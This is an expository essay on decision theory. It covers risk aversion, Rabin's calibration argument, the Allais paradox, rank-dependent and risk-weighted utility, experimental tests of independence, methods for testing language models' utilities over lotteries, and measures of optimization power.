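For the square root, A(x) is 1/(2x), and an even chance of €0 or €100 has a variance of 2,500. If she already has €10,000, the formula gives the correct premium of 6 cents. If she has €100, it gives €4.17, while the true premium is €4.29. If she has nothing, it gives €12.50, which is half the true premium, because all her wealth then depends on the gamble.

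With u(x) = −e^(−ax), the coefficient is a at every level of wealth. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is

−(1/a) · log(average of e^(−aX))

With an exponential utility function, adding €1,000 to every prize adds exactly €1,000 to the certainty equivalent. According to *Risk Sensitive Utility*, only linear and exponential functions have this property. If the risk-aversion coefficient a is 0.01 per euro, an even chance of €0 or €100 is worth €37.99, however rich the person is.

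Certainty equivalents of independent gambles also add up under an exponential u, so if the dispatcher is slightly cautious about one parcel, she will be unreasonably cautious about thousands. Suppose a is 0.1 per euro. An even chance of €0 or €10 from the pass is then worth €3.80 to her, so she sends a single parcel by the valley road for €4. But 10,000 parcels over the pass are worth only 10,000 times as much to her, about €37,990, so she would still choose the valley road for a sure €40,000, although the pass is almost certain to earn more.

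Square-root utility avoids this only if she starts with almost no money. If she starts with €1,000, her risk premium for the pass is less than one cent, so she sends even a single parcel by that route.

### Gambles without a quantity

Nobody who follows the weighted-sum rule can be risk-averse in units of u. The rule values a gamble at its average utility, so a sure final state with that utility is equally good, and the premium in units of u is always zero. Suppose somebody assigns utilities of 0, 5 and 10 to three final states, but refuses to trade the middle one for a 55% chance of the best and a 45% chance of the worst because she doesn't want to risk losing utility. Either she isn't following the rule, or 0, 5 and 10 aren't her utilities in the sense the rule requires.

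Risk aversion is always relative to some quantity other than utility, and whether someone is risk-averse can depend on which quantity we choose. Suppose a farmer has an even chance of getting a square field 100 metres on each side or no field at all, and finds this exactly as good as getting a field 50 metres on each side for certain. She is risk-neutral in side length, because the gamble's average is 50 metres, but risk-averse in area, because she values the gamble at 2,500 square metres when its average is 5,000.

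The parcel's three final states (never arriving, a day late, on time) aren't measured by any quantity, so nothing is halfway between a lost parcel and a punctual one until we assign utilities. If the dispatcher finds a day-late parcel (X1) exactly as good as a 70% chance of a punctual one (X2), we can't call her risk-averse or risk-seeking on that basis.

We can still compare her with another dispatcher who ranks the final states in the same order. Suppose a colleague finds X1 exactly as good as a 50% chance of X2. The function g that converts the colleague's utilities into hers takes 0 to 0, 0.5 to 0.7 and 1 to 1. It rises more steeply at first than later, so it is concave, and she is more risk-averse than her colleague.

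This means that whenever the colleague finds a sure final state at least as good as a gamble, so does she. If c is the colleague's utility function, hers is g(c). By Jensen's inequality, her expected utility for any gamble is at most g of the colleague's expected utility for it. If the colleague finds the sure state at least as good as the gamble, then her utility for that state is at least g of the colleague's expected utility for the gamble, and therefore at least her own expected utility for the gamble.

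Two people's risk aversion can be compared only if they rank the final states the same way. If the colleague preferred late parcels to punctual ones, a difference in their choices might only show that they want different things. Even if two people share a ranking, one may not be more risk-averse than the other overall. Suppose one has utilities of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 for four final states, and another has 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 1. The second person is less willing to give up the second-worst state for a gamble between the best and the worst, but more willing to give up the second-best state for such a gamble.

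For money, all of this agrees with the coefficient of risk aversion. In *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Cox and Sadiraj give a version of Arrow and Pratt's result that three conditions are equivalent: one person's coefficient is higher than another's at every point, her risk premium is higher for every gamble, and her utility function is a strictly concave transformation of the other's.

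### What the curve stands for

Bernoulli thought a ducat was worth less to a rich man than to a poor one, whether or not either of them gambled, and he used this to work out what each should pay for a lottery ticket. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead derived their utility function from a person's choices among gambles, so it is concave in money if the person is risk averse, whatever the reason.

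Two clerks might both value an even chance of €0 or €100 at €25, because both value a gamble by the probability-weighted sum of the square roots of its payoffs. One says that the first €25 would do as much for her as the next €75. The other says that every euro would be equally useful to her, but she hates taking chances. A third clerk could have some of each reason. If x euros are worth x^0.7 to her, and her aversion to risk is represented by raising that worth to the power 5/7, the result is also the square root of x.

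We couldn't tell the clerks apart by their choices among gambles for money, but we might by their choices without risk. Suppose every hour of work is equally unpleasant to them. The clerk who says each extra euro is less useful than the last should be willing to work as long for the first €25 as for the next €75, while the clerk who hates risk should be willing to work three times as long for the €75.

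The distinction doesn't affect which gamble a clerk should choose, but it matters to an employer who wants to divide a bonus where it will do the most good and knows only how the clerks choose among gambles. He would be wrong to conclude from those choices that €100 does the nervous clerk only twice as much good as €25.

Economists have nevertheless tended to explain caution by the diminishing value of each extra dollar. *The notion of a geocentric universe has come under criticism from Copernican* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, objects that this explanation remains standard although it is well known to fail for everyday gambles. The best-known argument against it is a calculation by the economist Matthew Rabin. The calculation doesn't depend on why the utility curve bends, so it applies equally to the clerk who hates taking chances.

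### Rabin's calculation

Suppose a woman would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. Many people would find that reasonable. Rabin showed in 2000 that if her u is a concave function of her total wealth and she follows the weighted-sum rule, she must also refuse some bets that no sensible person would refuse. Cox and Sadiraj set out the steps of the argument.

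Let her wealth be w. Since she refuses the bet, the $110 can't add more utility than losing the $100 would take away:

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100)

Because u is concave, its slope falls as she gets richer. The gain on the left is therefore at least 110 times the slope at the top, and the loss on the right is at most 100 times the slope at the bottom:

110·u′(w + 110) ≤ 100·u′(w − 100)

The two points are $210 apart, so whenever her wealth rises by $210, the utility of an additional dollar falls to at most 10/11 of what it was. If she became $21,000 richer, this would happen 100 times, and an additional dollar would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth to her now.

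We can choose the unit so that an additional dollar is worth 1 at her present wealth, and then add up what gains and losses are worth in steps of $210:

| Step | Most that a gain can add | Least that a loss takes away |
|---|---|---|
| First $210 | 210 | 210 |
| Second $210 | 191 | 231 |
| Third $210 | 174 | 254 |
| First eight steps together | 1,232 | 2,402 |

The gains keep shrinking by the same factor, so even infinitely many of them add up to no more than 210 × 11 = 2,310. A loss of eight steps, or $1,680, outweighs that total. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining any amount, even a billion dollars.

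These bounds understate her risk aversion. A person with an exponential u and a coefficient of 0.00091 per dollar only just refuses an even bet to lose $100 or win $110, but she also refuses every even bet that could lose her $762 or more, however much she could win.

The argument holds even if a billionaire would accept the small bet, because it requires refusal only over a limited range of wealth. In a version Rubinstein gives in *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (2006), somebody refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 at any wealth up to $4,000. If she has $3,000, she must then refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $64,000.

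Even very rich people refuse bets of this kind. *Anomalies in expected utility theory* describes an experiment in which Barberis and colleagues offered clients of a bank's private wealth division an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. The clients' median wealth was above $10 million, and 71% of them turned the bet down. Under Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function, only someone with total wealth of $5,500 or less would refuse.

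Rabin and Thaler (2001), in *Anomalies*, concluded that a concave utility of wealth doesn't plausibly explain risk aversion in most of the cases for which economists use it. Their conclusion applies less to Bernoulli's merchant, because his cargo may be most of what he owns. Bernoulli noted that averaging the money is nearly right when the stakes are small compared with a person's fortune.

### Utility of gains and losses

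Rabin's calculation combines the weighted-sum rule with the assumption that the agent's final states are levels of total wealth. Cox and Sadiraj reply that the axioms don't define what the prizes are. If u is a function of income, meaning the amount won or lost, then refusing the small bet at every level of wealth constrains u only near zero, and Rabin can't repeat the inference in $210 steps.

They give an example in which u(y) is 0.9y + 0.1 for incomes below $1 and y^0.9 above that. This person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, because she would need to win about $149 to accept. But she accepts an even chance of losing $1,680 if she can win at least $3,412, which is not an absurd preference.

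Rubinstein, in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, makes a similar reply and points out a problem with it. Suppose we hand this person $1,000 and then offer her an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. She refuses. If we instead offer her either $1,000 for sure or an even chance of $900 or $1,110, her utilities are about 501 for the sure amount and 503 for the gamble, so she takes the gamble. Both choices are between the same levels of wealth with the same probabilities. Now suppose she chooses the gamble, we pay her $1,000 of it in advance, and we give her a last chance to cancel the rest. Her utility function for income doesn't determine what she will do, because she would keep the gamble if she applied the function to the whole amount and cancel if she applied it only to the remaining part.

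She could defend herself by saying that the loss of $100 is itself bad, apart from leaving her $100 poorer. Then "$900, after losing $100" and "$900, as a prize" would be different final states. As with the parent and the coin, this defence works only if she thinks the difference is worth caring about. Many people who refuse the small bet would be embarrassed to learn that they accept it when it is worded differently.

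Wakker (2005), in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem*, argues that utility of income is reference dependence, the central idea of prospect theory, and not part of expected utility theory. Under reference dependence, people judge results as gains or losses from a starting point that can shift from one choice to the next. The dispute is partly about names, but Wakker also shows that the explanation needs little curvature. If u is a straight line for gains and a straight line twice as steep for losses, a person refuses to risk $100 for $110 and accepts a risk of $1,680 for anything above $3,360. He proves that u can even bend upwards on both sides of the kink while the person still prefers the average of every gamble to the gamble, as long as she takes the sure amount as her starting point and u is always steeper for losses than for gains. He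 thinks most of the risk aversion people show comes from losses weighing more than gains, and that economists had to bend their utility curves too far because they left this out.

A fixed dislike of gambling would also fit the choices. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Rabin's paradox* describes somebody who gets so upset about gambling that an average profit of $5 doesn't make up for it, though an enormous profit does. But subtracting a fixed amount from the value of every uncertain option gives us the dispatcher who would rather lose her parcel for certain than have a 1% chance of its arriving.

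Giving up the weighted sum doesn't necessarily remove the problem either. Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to general theories that don't use a weighted sum. Cox and Sadiraj find another version that applies even to utility of income. Suppose somebody prefers gaining x dollars for sure to an even chance of gaining x − 100 or x + 110, for every x above 100. She must then prefer a sure gain of $6,000 to an even chance of gaining $4,000 or any other prize, however large. Cox and Sadiraj don't claim that people have such preferences. Wakker thinks the corresponding assumptions about prospect theory are implausible, because people are much less cautious when every result is a gain.

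### Testing the explanations

In *Resolving Rabin's Paradox*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017) compare people with different wealth, because an experimenter can't make the same person rich and then poor to see whether she keeps refusing a bet. They argue that if a person refuses to risk €10 to win €11, and most people who are €11 richer also refuse, she would probably still refuse if she had €11 more. They credit Cox and others (2013) with the first empirical evidence for the preferences Rabin assumed.

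To find the cause, Bleichrodt and colleagues distinguish two ways of adding an amount to somebody's wealth. She might already have the amount and be used to it when she considers a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €11. Or the experimenter might add the amount to the prizes, so that she chooses between the amount for sure and an even chance of €10 less or €11 more. Any theory in which only final wealth matters must predict the same choice in both cases, however it handles probabilities. If people are cautious in the first case but not in the second, the cause must be their starting point.

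In one experiment on Rabin's paradox, reference dependence explained why people refused small bets. The curvature of utility played no role, and neither did uneven weighting of probabilities. This doesn't show that people are right to refuse such bets, and Wakker notes that most theorists don't regard reference dependence as rational.

A woman with $20,000 who wants to value her total wealth by Bernoulli's logarithm can therefore treat Rabin's calculation as advice. An even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 is worth about $4.72 to her, so she should take it, even if it makes her uncomfortable. If she still thinks it reasonable to refuse at every level of wealth, and cares about the loss only for its effect on her wealth, then any concave u that represents her preferences by a weighted sum also implies that she refuses the billion-dollar bet.

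## Rules that weight probabilities unevenly

A woman who refuses the small bet at every level of wealth but would accept the billion-dollar bet could keep a utility function for wealth and change how probabilities enter V.

The utilities of the final states leave plenty of room for this. Suppose the dispatcher's utilities for X0, X1 and X2 are 0, 0.7 and 1. The rules in this table all use these utilities, and all value a sure final state at its utility, but they disagree about the river (with chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3) and the pass:

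| Rule | Valley road | River | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst possible result | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven weighting, r(p) = p² | 0.7 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| Weighted sum | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Uneven weighting, r(p) = √p | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.707 |
| Best possible result | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

Under the top three rules, the parcel goes by the valley road. With r(p) = √p it goes by the river, and under the last rule the river and the pass tie. The rules that use r come from a theory that economists developed largely in response to a pair of choices Maurice Allais devised.

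### The Allais choices

Allais, a French economist, published his example in 1953, with prizes in francs. In the usual dollar version, each gamble is a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

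A person chooses between A and B, and separately between C and D. Many people choose A and D. They choose A because it makes them rich for certain, and D because a 10% chance and an 11% chance feel much the same and $5 million is a lot more than $1 million.

No utility function fits both choices under the weighted-sum rule. We can set u(nothing) to 0 and u($1 million) to 1, and write h for u($5 million). Choosing A over B requires

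1 > 0.89 + 0.1·h, so h < 1.1

Choosing D over C requires

0.1·h > 0.11, so h > 1.1

The proof doesn't assume anything about the shape of u, so no amount of curvature helps.

The choice between A and B differs from the choice between C and D only in the last column of the table, where both options in each pair give the same result. Independence requires a person to ignore that column. Raiffa presents the same choices as a draw from an urn of 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, followed by a decision.

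### Weighting by rank

One way to allow A and D is to apply a function to each probability before averaging. If a person squares the probabilities, the two outcomes of an even gamble between $99 and $100 each get a weight of ¼. With utility measured in dollars, the gamble is then worth $49.75, so she would prefer $50 for sure to a gamble that pays at least $99.

In 1982 the Australian economist John Quiggin published a way around this, now called rank-dependent utility. It applies the function to the probability of getting *at least* a certain result. We rank the possible results from worst to best, x1, x2, x3 and so on, start with the utility of the worst, and add each improvement in turn:

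V = u(x1) + r(chance of x2 or better) · [u(x2) − u(x1)] + r(chance of x3 or better) · [u(x3) − u(x2)] + …

The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the rule gives the weighted sum. If r(p) is 0 for every p below 1, only the worst possible result counts.

In the $99 example, the gamble is now worth 99 + r(½) · 1, which is at least $99 whatever r is. More generally, if r always increases, moving probability from a worse result to a better one raises V, because it makes at least one improvement more likely and none less likely.

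With r(p) = p² and h = 2, the Allais gambles have these values:

- A: 1
- B: 0.99² · 1 + 0.1² · 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² · 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.1² · 2 = 0.02

So this person chooses A and D. In B, the 1% chance of nothing has a weight of 1 − 0.99², or almost 2%, and the 10% chance of $5 million has a weight of only 1%.

We didn't need to choose h carefully. A beats B if r(0.1) · (h − 1) is less than 1 − r(0.99), and D beats C if it is greater than r(0.11) − r(0.1). When r(p) = p², both conditions hold for every h between 1.21 and 2.99. Under the weighted-sum rule, 1 − r(0.99) and r(0.11) − r(0.1) are both 0.01, so no h satisfies both conditions.

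If r is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as p rises, then 1 − r(0.99) is always greater than r(0.11) − r(0.1). A person with a convex r can therefore choose A and D, but never B and C.

### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

Economists have mostly used rank-dependent utility to describe how people choose. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that choosing this way can also be rational. She calls her version risk-weighted expected utility and applies it to a person's degrees of belief.

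On Buchak's account, u represents how much a person wants each result, and the person's probabilities represent how likely they think each result is. These don't settle how much a chance of something better should count against a guarantee of something worse. The weighted-sum rule fixes this in the same way for everyone, but Buchak thinks each person may decide it for themselves, and r represents what they decide.

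She keeps a restricted form of independence. Suppose several gambles give the same result on some tickets, and the tickets can be ordered from worst to best result in the same way for every gamble, allowing ties. If we change the shared result without changing that order, preferences among the gambles must stay the same. This condition does not cover the Allais choices, because ticket 1 gives a worse result than tickets 12–100 in B and a better one in C.

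The theory also separates the two clerks who valued an even chance of €0 or €100 at €25. The clerk who finds each extra euro less useful has u(x) = √x and follows the weighted-sum rule. The clerk who hates taking chances can have u(x) = x and r(p) = p², which also makes the gamble worth ¼ · €100 = €25. They agree at other odds too, because both value a chance p of €100 at 100·p² euros. But if we add €100 to both prizes of the even gamble, the first clerk values it at €145.71 and the second at €125. So their choices among gambles can distinguish them after all, if we assume each follows a rule of this kind.

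Uneven weighting can also produce the choices that were a problem for a concave u. If u is linear in money and r(½) is 0.47, a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, because 0.47 · 210 is less than 100. But she accepts an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining $1,895. However, the experiment on Rabin's paradox traced refusals like the first to reference dependence and found no role for uneven weighting.

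### Machina's local utility functions

Machina showed in 1982 that much of expected utility theory still holds without independence, as long as V is smooth. A smooth curve looks straight if we magnify a small enough piece of it. Similarly, a smooth V looks like a weighted sum if we consider only mixtures close to a given one.

We can see this with the person who has r(p) = p² and h = 2. Let p0 be her chance of nothing and p5 her chance of $5 million. Then

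V = (1 − p0)² + p5²

If we move a little probability from nothing to $1 million, V rises at a rate of 2(1 − p0). If we move a little from $1 million to $5 million, it rises at a rate of 2·p5. So for small changes she behaves as if she had utilities of 0 for nothing, 2(1 − p0) for $1 million and 2(1 − p0) + 2·p5 for $5 million. This is her local utility function. For a mixture Q close to P,

V(Q) − V(P) ≈ sum over the results of (local utility at P) · (change in probability)

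For somebody who follows the weighted-sum rule, the local utility function is the same everywhere. This person's varies. If we rescale it so that $1 million always has a utility of 1, then the local utility of $5 million is 1 + p5/(1 − p0):

| Near | Local utility of $5 million |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 1.10 |
| C | 1 |
| D | 2 |

The Allais choices depend on whether this number is above or below 1.1. Along the straight line from A to B, it stays below 1.1 for 99% of the way, so almost every step makes her worse off. Along the line from C to D, it rises above 1.1 after about 11% of the way, and every later step makes her better off. She would therefore turn down a small move from C towards D, even though she prefers D to C.

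We can carry over results from expected utility theory by adding up the small steps along a line. If all of a person's local utility functions increase with money, then every step towards a dominating mixture is an improvement, so V respects stochastic dominance. If the functions are all concave in money, she dislikes any change that spreads out the prizes without changing their average.

Machina also conjectured that people's local utility functions become more risk-averse as the mixtures get better. This would explain why people choose the safer option between A and B but the riskier one between C and D. Economists call this pattern "fanning out" because the lines that join equally good mixtures in the triangle spread apart, whereas under the weighted-sum rule they are parallel.

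The method requires V to be smooth. The dispatcher who judges outputs by their worst result has no local utility function at X2, because V drops from 1 to 0 as soon as there is any chance of losing the parcel.

### Objections to uneven weighting

These rules violate independence, so the sure-loss argument applies to people who follow them, and so do Machina's and McClennen's answers to it. Another objection is that attitudes to risk belong in the final states rather than in the rule for weighting probabilities. On this view, if a person minds that a gamble might leave her with nothing, the final states should include her disappointment or regret, and we can then average utilities as usual.

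Buchak replies that some of what people care about belongs to a gamble as a whole. A parcel that arrives on time may be no worse for having been at risk on the way, and the dispatcher may feel no regret or anxiety about it. She may still want a route with a good guaranteed minimum, and a minimum isn't a feature of any one final state. We could include the whole gamble in the description of each final state, as Stefánsson and Bradley do when they let people value chances in themselves, but Buchak's dispatcher cares about chances only as a means to getting the parcel delivered.

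These rules can also give people a reason to avoid free information. Suppose the dispatcher has r(p) = p² and can listen to a forecast for the pass. Half the time the forecast is good, and a parcel sent over the pass then has a 90% chance of arriving on time. Otherwise the chance is 10%. After a good forecast she would take the pass, since its value is 0.9² = 0.81 and the valley road's is 0.7. After a bad one she would take the valley road.

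If she listens, then, she has a 5% chance of losing the parcel, a 50% chance of delivering it late and a 45% chance of delivering it on time:

V = 0.95² · 0.7 + 0.45² · 0.3 ≈ 0.69

That is less than the 0.7 she gets from the valley road without listening, so she would rather not hear the forecast. Under the weighted-sum rule, listening would be worth 0.8, so she would want to hear it. Free information can never leave a person worse off under that rule, because she can always ignore it.

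Buchak accepts this consequence. Even good evidence can mislead, and here it would lead the dispatcher to lose a parcel one time in twenty. Somebody who gives extra weight to the worst possibilities may reasonably decline the evidence to avoid being misled. I find this hard to accept in the dispatcher's case, because she agrees that after a good forecast she would be right to take the pass.

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised another problem in 2017. Buchak's rule should apply to everything at stake in a person's life, but the Allais choices that motivate it consider one gamble alone. Suppose the rest of a person's life will give her a utility spread evenly between 0 and 100, whatever happens in the gamble. With r(p) = p² and h = 2 again, her whole prospects are worth about:

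| Gamble | Value together with the rest of her life |
|---|---|
| A | 34.33 |
| B | 34.42 |
| C | 33.44 |
| D | 33.53 |

She now chooses B and D, as the weighted-sum rule recommends. A small prize raises her utility by the same amount whether the rest of her life goes badly or well, so the extra weight on the bad cases and the reduced weight on the good ones cancel out, and the prize adds roughly its average utility. The problem is worse for everyday gambles than for gambles over millions of dollars, which may not be small compared with the rest of someone's life. A defender of uneven weighting could let people evaluate some decisions in isolation, but would then have to explain which ones.

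### How often people choose A and D

In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies. According to *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, they found the usual paradox in 38, no paradox in 27 and the reverse in 16. In the usual paradox, people who choose A and D outnumber those who choose B and C by more than chance would explain.

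The results depend heavily on the details of the experiment. John Conlisk gave 236 students Allais's original choices with imaginary prizes. About 44% chose A and D, and 7% chose B and C. When he presented the gambles to another 212 in three steps, 11% chose A and D, and 17% chose B and C. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller ran laboratory sessions with a top prize of about $28, and only 10 of 153 people made either pair of choices.

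Blavatskyy and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature, using a slightly larger set of 83 experiments. Presenting the gambles as plain lists of probabilities, instead of in stages or as frequencies, raised the share of people choosing A and D by 13.5 percentage points. Multiplying the prizes by ten raised it by about 11 points for real prizes and 4 for imaginary ones. The share was also higher when the middle prize was close to the top one.

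The reverse pattern tends to appear when the risky option gives equal chances of the top prize and of nothing. In B, by contrast, winning the top prize is ten times as likely as winning nothing. In one experiment, Pavlo Blavatskyy set both chances at 25%. Of his 70 subjects, 44% made the choices that correspond to B and C, and 4% made those that correspond to A and D.

Blavatskyy and colleagues conclude that the paradox is fragile. Its direction is fragile, but choosing B and C violates the weighted-sum rule just as much as choosing A and D. In the experiment with the strongest reversal, 59% of subjects violated the rule one way or the other. The reversals are also a problem for rank-dependent utility with a convex r, which can't produce B and C. A different r could, but the same r would also have to explain the usual pattern.

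### Noise and the common-ratio pattern

Random errors can produce a common-ratio effect even when everybody follows the weighted-sum rule. The dispatcher with the common-ratio pattern preferred X1 to an 80% chance of X2, but a 20% chance of X2 to a 25% chance of X1. Suppose everybody follows the rule and finds X1 slightly better than the 80% chance of X2, but makes random errors in judging the utilities of the gambles. The difference in expected utility is only a quarter as large in the second pair, so errors of the same size reverse the choice more often. Under a standard (logistic) model of errors, if 80% of people choose X1 in the first pair, then 59% choose the 25% chance of X1 in the second. An experimenter who compared only these percentages would see a common-ratio effect, even though nobody's preferences have that pattern.

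McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, an online experiment in which 900 participants gave valuations instead of making choices. In one task, participants stated the sure amount they considered as good as a risky gamble. In the other, the gamble's chance of winning was scaled down, and participants stated an equally good amount to be won with a probability reduced by the same factor. Under the weighted-sum rule, both answers should be the same, and random errors should average out. They found no systematic common-ratio preference. They also gave the same people ordinary choices, and showed how noise could produce the effect without the preference.

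Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, dispute this conclusion. They point out that adding a separate error to each gamble's expected utility gives people preferences that almost never satisfy independence. If the errors are instead in u itself, so that a person follows the weighted-sum rule with a slightly different u each time, the percentages in the two pairs should be equal. They argue that valuations are biased too, because when u is curved, errors that are symmetric in utility aren't symmetric in money and so don't average out.

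They recommend checking whether the majority preference changes from the first pair to the second. In the example with random errors, the majority shrank from 80% to 59% but still favored X1. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% chose the sure prize in the first pair and 65% chose the less likely but larger prize in the second. Errors of that kind can't explain this change. By this test, 41% of 143 earlier experimental designs show the common-ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. In the data of McGranaghan and colleagues, the effect and its reverse each appear in 10% of the designs.

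The choice of prizes and odds may explain part of the difference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated how a person who weights probabilities unevenly would respond to 3,645 pairs of choices with different numbers. The common-ratio pattern appeared in only 383 pairs, and in all of those the sure prize was within 20% of the gamble's average payoff. So an experiment with arbitrary numbers will usually miss uneven weighting, while one that uses only the traditional numbers will make it look more common than it is.

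Uneven weighting may still be the wrong explanation. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) studied the two patterns together across many prizes and probabilities. They report regularities inconsistent with leading alternatives to expected utility theory, and propose a model based on "upside potential".

### Second thoughts about independence

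Savage reportedly chose A and D. He later changed his mind and wrote, "I have corrected an error." *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tested whether other people also see their violations of the axioms as errors.

Nielsen and Rehbeck showed 110 subjects, mostly Ohio State University students, several axioms drawn as rules about coloured circles, where each colour stood for an unknown lottery. Subjects could let a rule choose for them or choose for themselves, and their answer could affect what they were paid. Independence was adopted by 83% of them. To check that people weren't just accepting any rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of independence, which reverses a preference whenever both options are mixed with a third, and only 14% adopted it.

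The subjects then chose between actual lotteries, and 75% of those who had adopted independence violated it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict and let them change the lottery choices, drop the rule or leave everything alone. They ran a shorter version online with 500 people:

| Conflict with | Cases | Changed the lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
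|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(The remaining subjects made changes that didn't remove the conflict, or both dropped the rule and changed their lotteries.)

Across all six axioms in the laboratory, people changed their lottery choices in 47% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes. This is convincing for transitivity, where people corrected their choices in 66% of cases. It is much less convincing for independence, because online, people who had adopted the opposite of independence changed their lotteries to fit it just as often as people who had adopted independence. The changes may show only that people are willing to go along with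 a rule they have already accepted.

The online subjects also took a test of whether they stop to question an intuitive answer. Those with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their lotteries as to drop independence (36% versus 17%), while those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% versus 30%). If reflection led people to independence, we would expect the more reflective subjects to favour it more.

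The 2026 paper *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* observes that experiments of this kind all involve some "education" or "preaching". Even if everyone gave in to the preaching, that would show that people find the independence axiom more convincing than their own choices once they have seen both, but it wouldn't prove that rationality requires the axiom.

### Testing language models

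Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a language model's utility for a lottery matches the weighted sum of the utilities of its outcomes. They asked a model to choose between two options described in words, then repeated the question with the order reversed. They estimated each option's utility from how often the model chose it. Some options were lotteries, and they compared each lottery's estimated utility with the weighted sum. The difference tended to be smaller in more capable models, including for uncertain events where the question didn't state the probabilities.

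This comparison needs cardinal utilities, which depend on an assumption about how the model's answers vary. An outcome that wins 90% of the time gets a bigger lead in utility than one that wins 60% of the time, but how much bigger depends on that assumption. A different assumption would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others, so the weighted sum might fit better or worse even with the same answers.

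A small average difference also doesn't rule out the Allais pattern. The person with r(p) = p² and h = 2 values the four gambles at 1, 0.9901, 0.0121 and 0.02, while their weighted sums are 1, 1.09, 0.11 and 0.2. The average difference is less than 5% of the difference in value between the worst and best prizes. A researcher who measured only that average might call the fit good, even though this person makes both Allais choices.

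It would be more informative to ask a model to choose between A and B and between C and D many times, in different words and orders. If it usually picks A over B and D over C, no u fits its usual choices under the weighted-sum rule, and we can learn this without estimating a scale. The prizes and odds should be new, since a model may have learned the textbook answer to Allais's own example. They should also vary widely, since Echenique and Tserenjigmid's simulated person showed her uneven weighting in only about one pair in ten.

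Passing such a test would show that a weighted sum describes the model's answers about lotteries in a prompt. To learn whether the sum also describes how the model acts when its own outputs have uncertain results, researchers would have to put the model in situations where it must act.

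## Measuring optimization when outcomes are uncertain

The 2012 exchange about weighted sums began with an attempt to measure how effectively a system achieves its goals. Armstrong was examining a measure that requires only a ranking of final states, and he asked what happens to it when the system brings about a mixture of those states.

### Bits of optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks how small a target a system hits. To answer, we need the system's ranking of the possibilities and some way to measure how large a set of them is. If there are finitely many, we can just count:

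optimization power = log₂(number of possibilities / number at least as good as the one achieved)

Armstrong's example has eight equally likely final states. We can number them 0 to 7, from worst to best, and use each state's number as its utility. If the system achieves state 6, only states 6 and 7 are at least that good. They make up a quarter of the possibilities, so the system scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits of optimization. It would score 3 bits for state 7, 1 bit for state 4, and none for state 0.

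"Equally likely" describes what would happen without the system. According to *Optimization*, a reference page that Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, optimization power is the surprise we would feel at the result if no optimizer were present. A result so good that it would take a million random tries to match represents about 19.9 bits of optimization power. If some states are more likely than others without the system, we add up the states' probabilities instead of counting the states. These probabilities form the default mixture.

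The bits measure what a system achieves, which depends on its circumstances as well as its skill. Armstrong accepts that a foolish king therefore has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. The bits also don't measure how strong the evidence for an optimizer is. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post supposes that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

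### Why the bits don't average

Suppose the system has an even chance of ending in state 4 or state 7. Armstrong first tries the rule for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. That rule averages the figures for the two states and adds one bit for not knowing which will occur. The result is ½ · 1 + ½ · 3 + 1 = 3 bits, the same as for state 7, the best state. But an even chance of state 7 or a worse state can't be as good as state 7 for certain.

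Without the extra bit, the average is 2, the same as for state 6. Armstrong shows that this can't be right either, by changing the utilities without changing the ranking of the pure states. If state 7 is worth ten trillion, the gamble is worth about five trillion, far more than state 6. If we then make state 6 worth ten trillion minus one, it is far better than the gamble. The average stays at 2 in both cases because the pure states keep the same bits.

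Averaging the bits is the weighted-sum rule with bits in place of u. Two functions whose weighted sums rank all mixtures alike can differ only in their zero and unit, so averaging ranks every mixture as the system does only if the system's utilities, on some scale, are 0, 0.19, 0.42, 0.68, 1, 1.42, 2 and 3. Going from state 6 to state 7 would then have to be worth as much to the system as going from state 4 to state 6.

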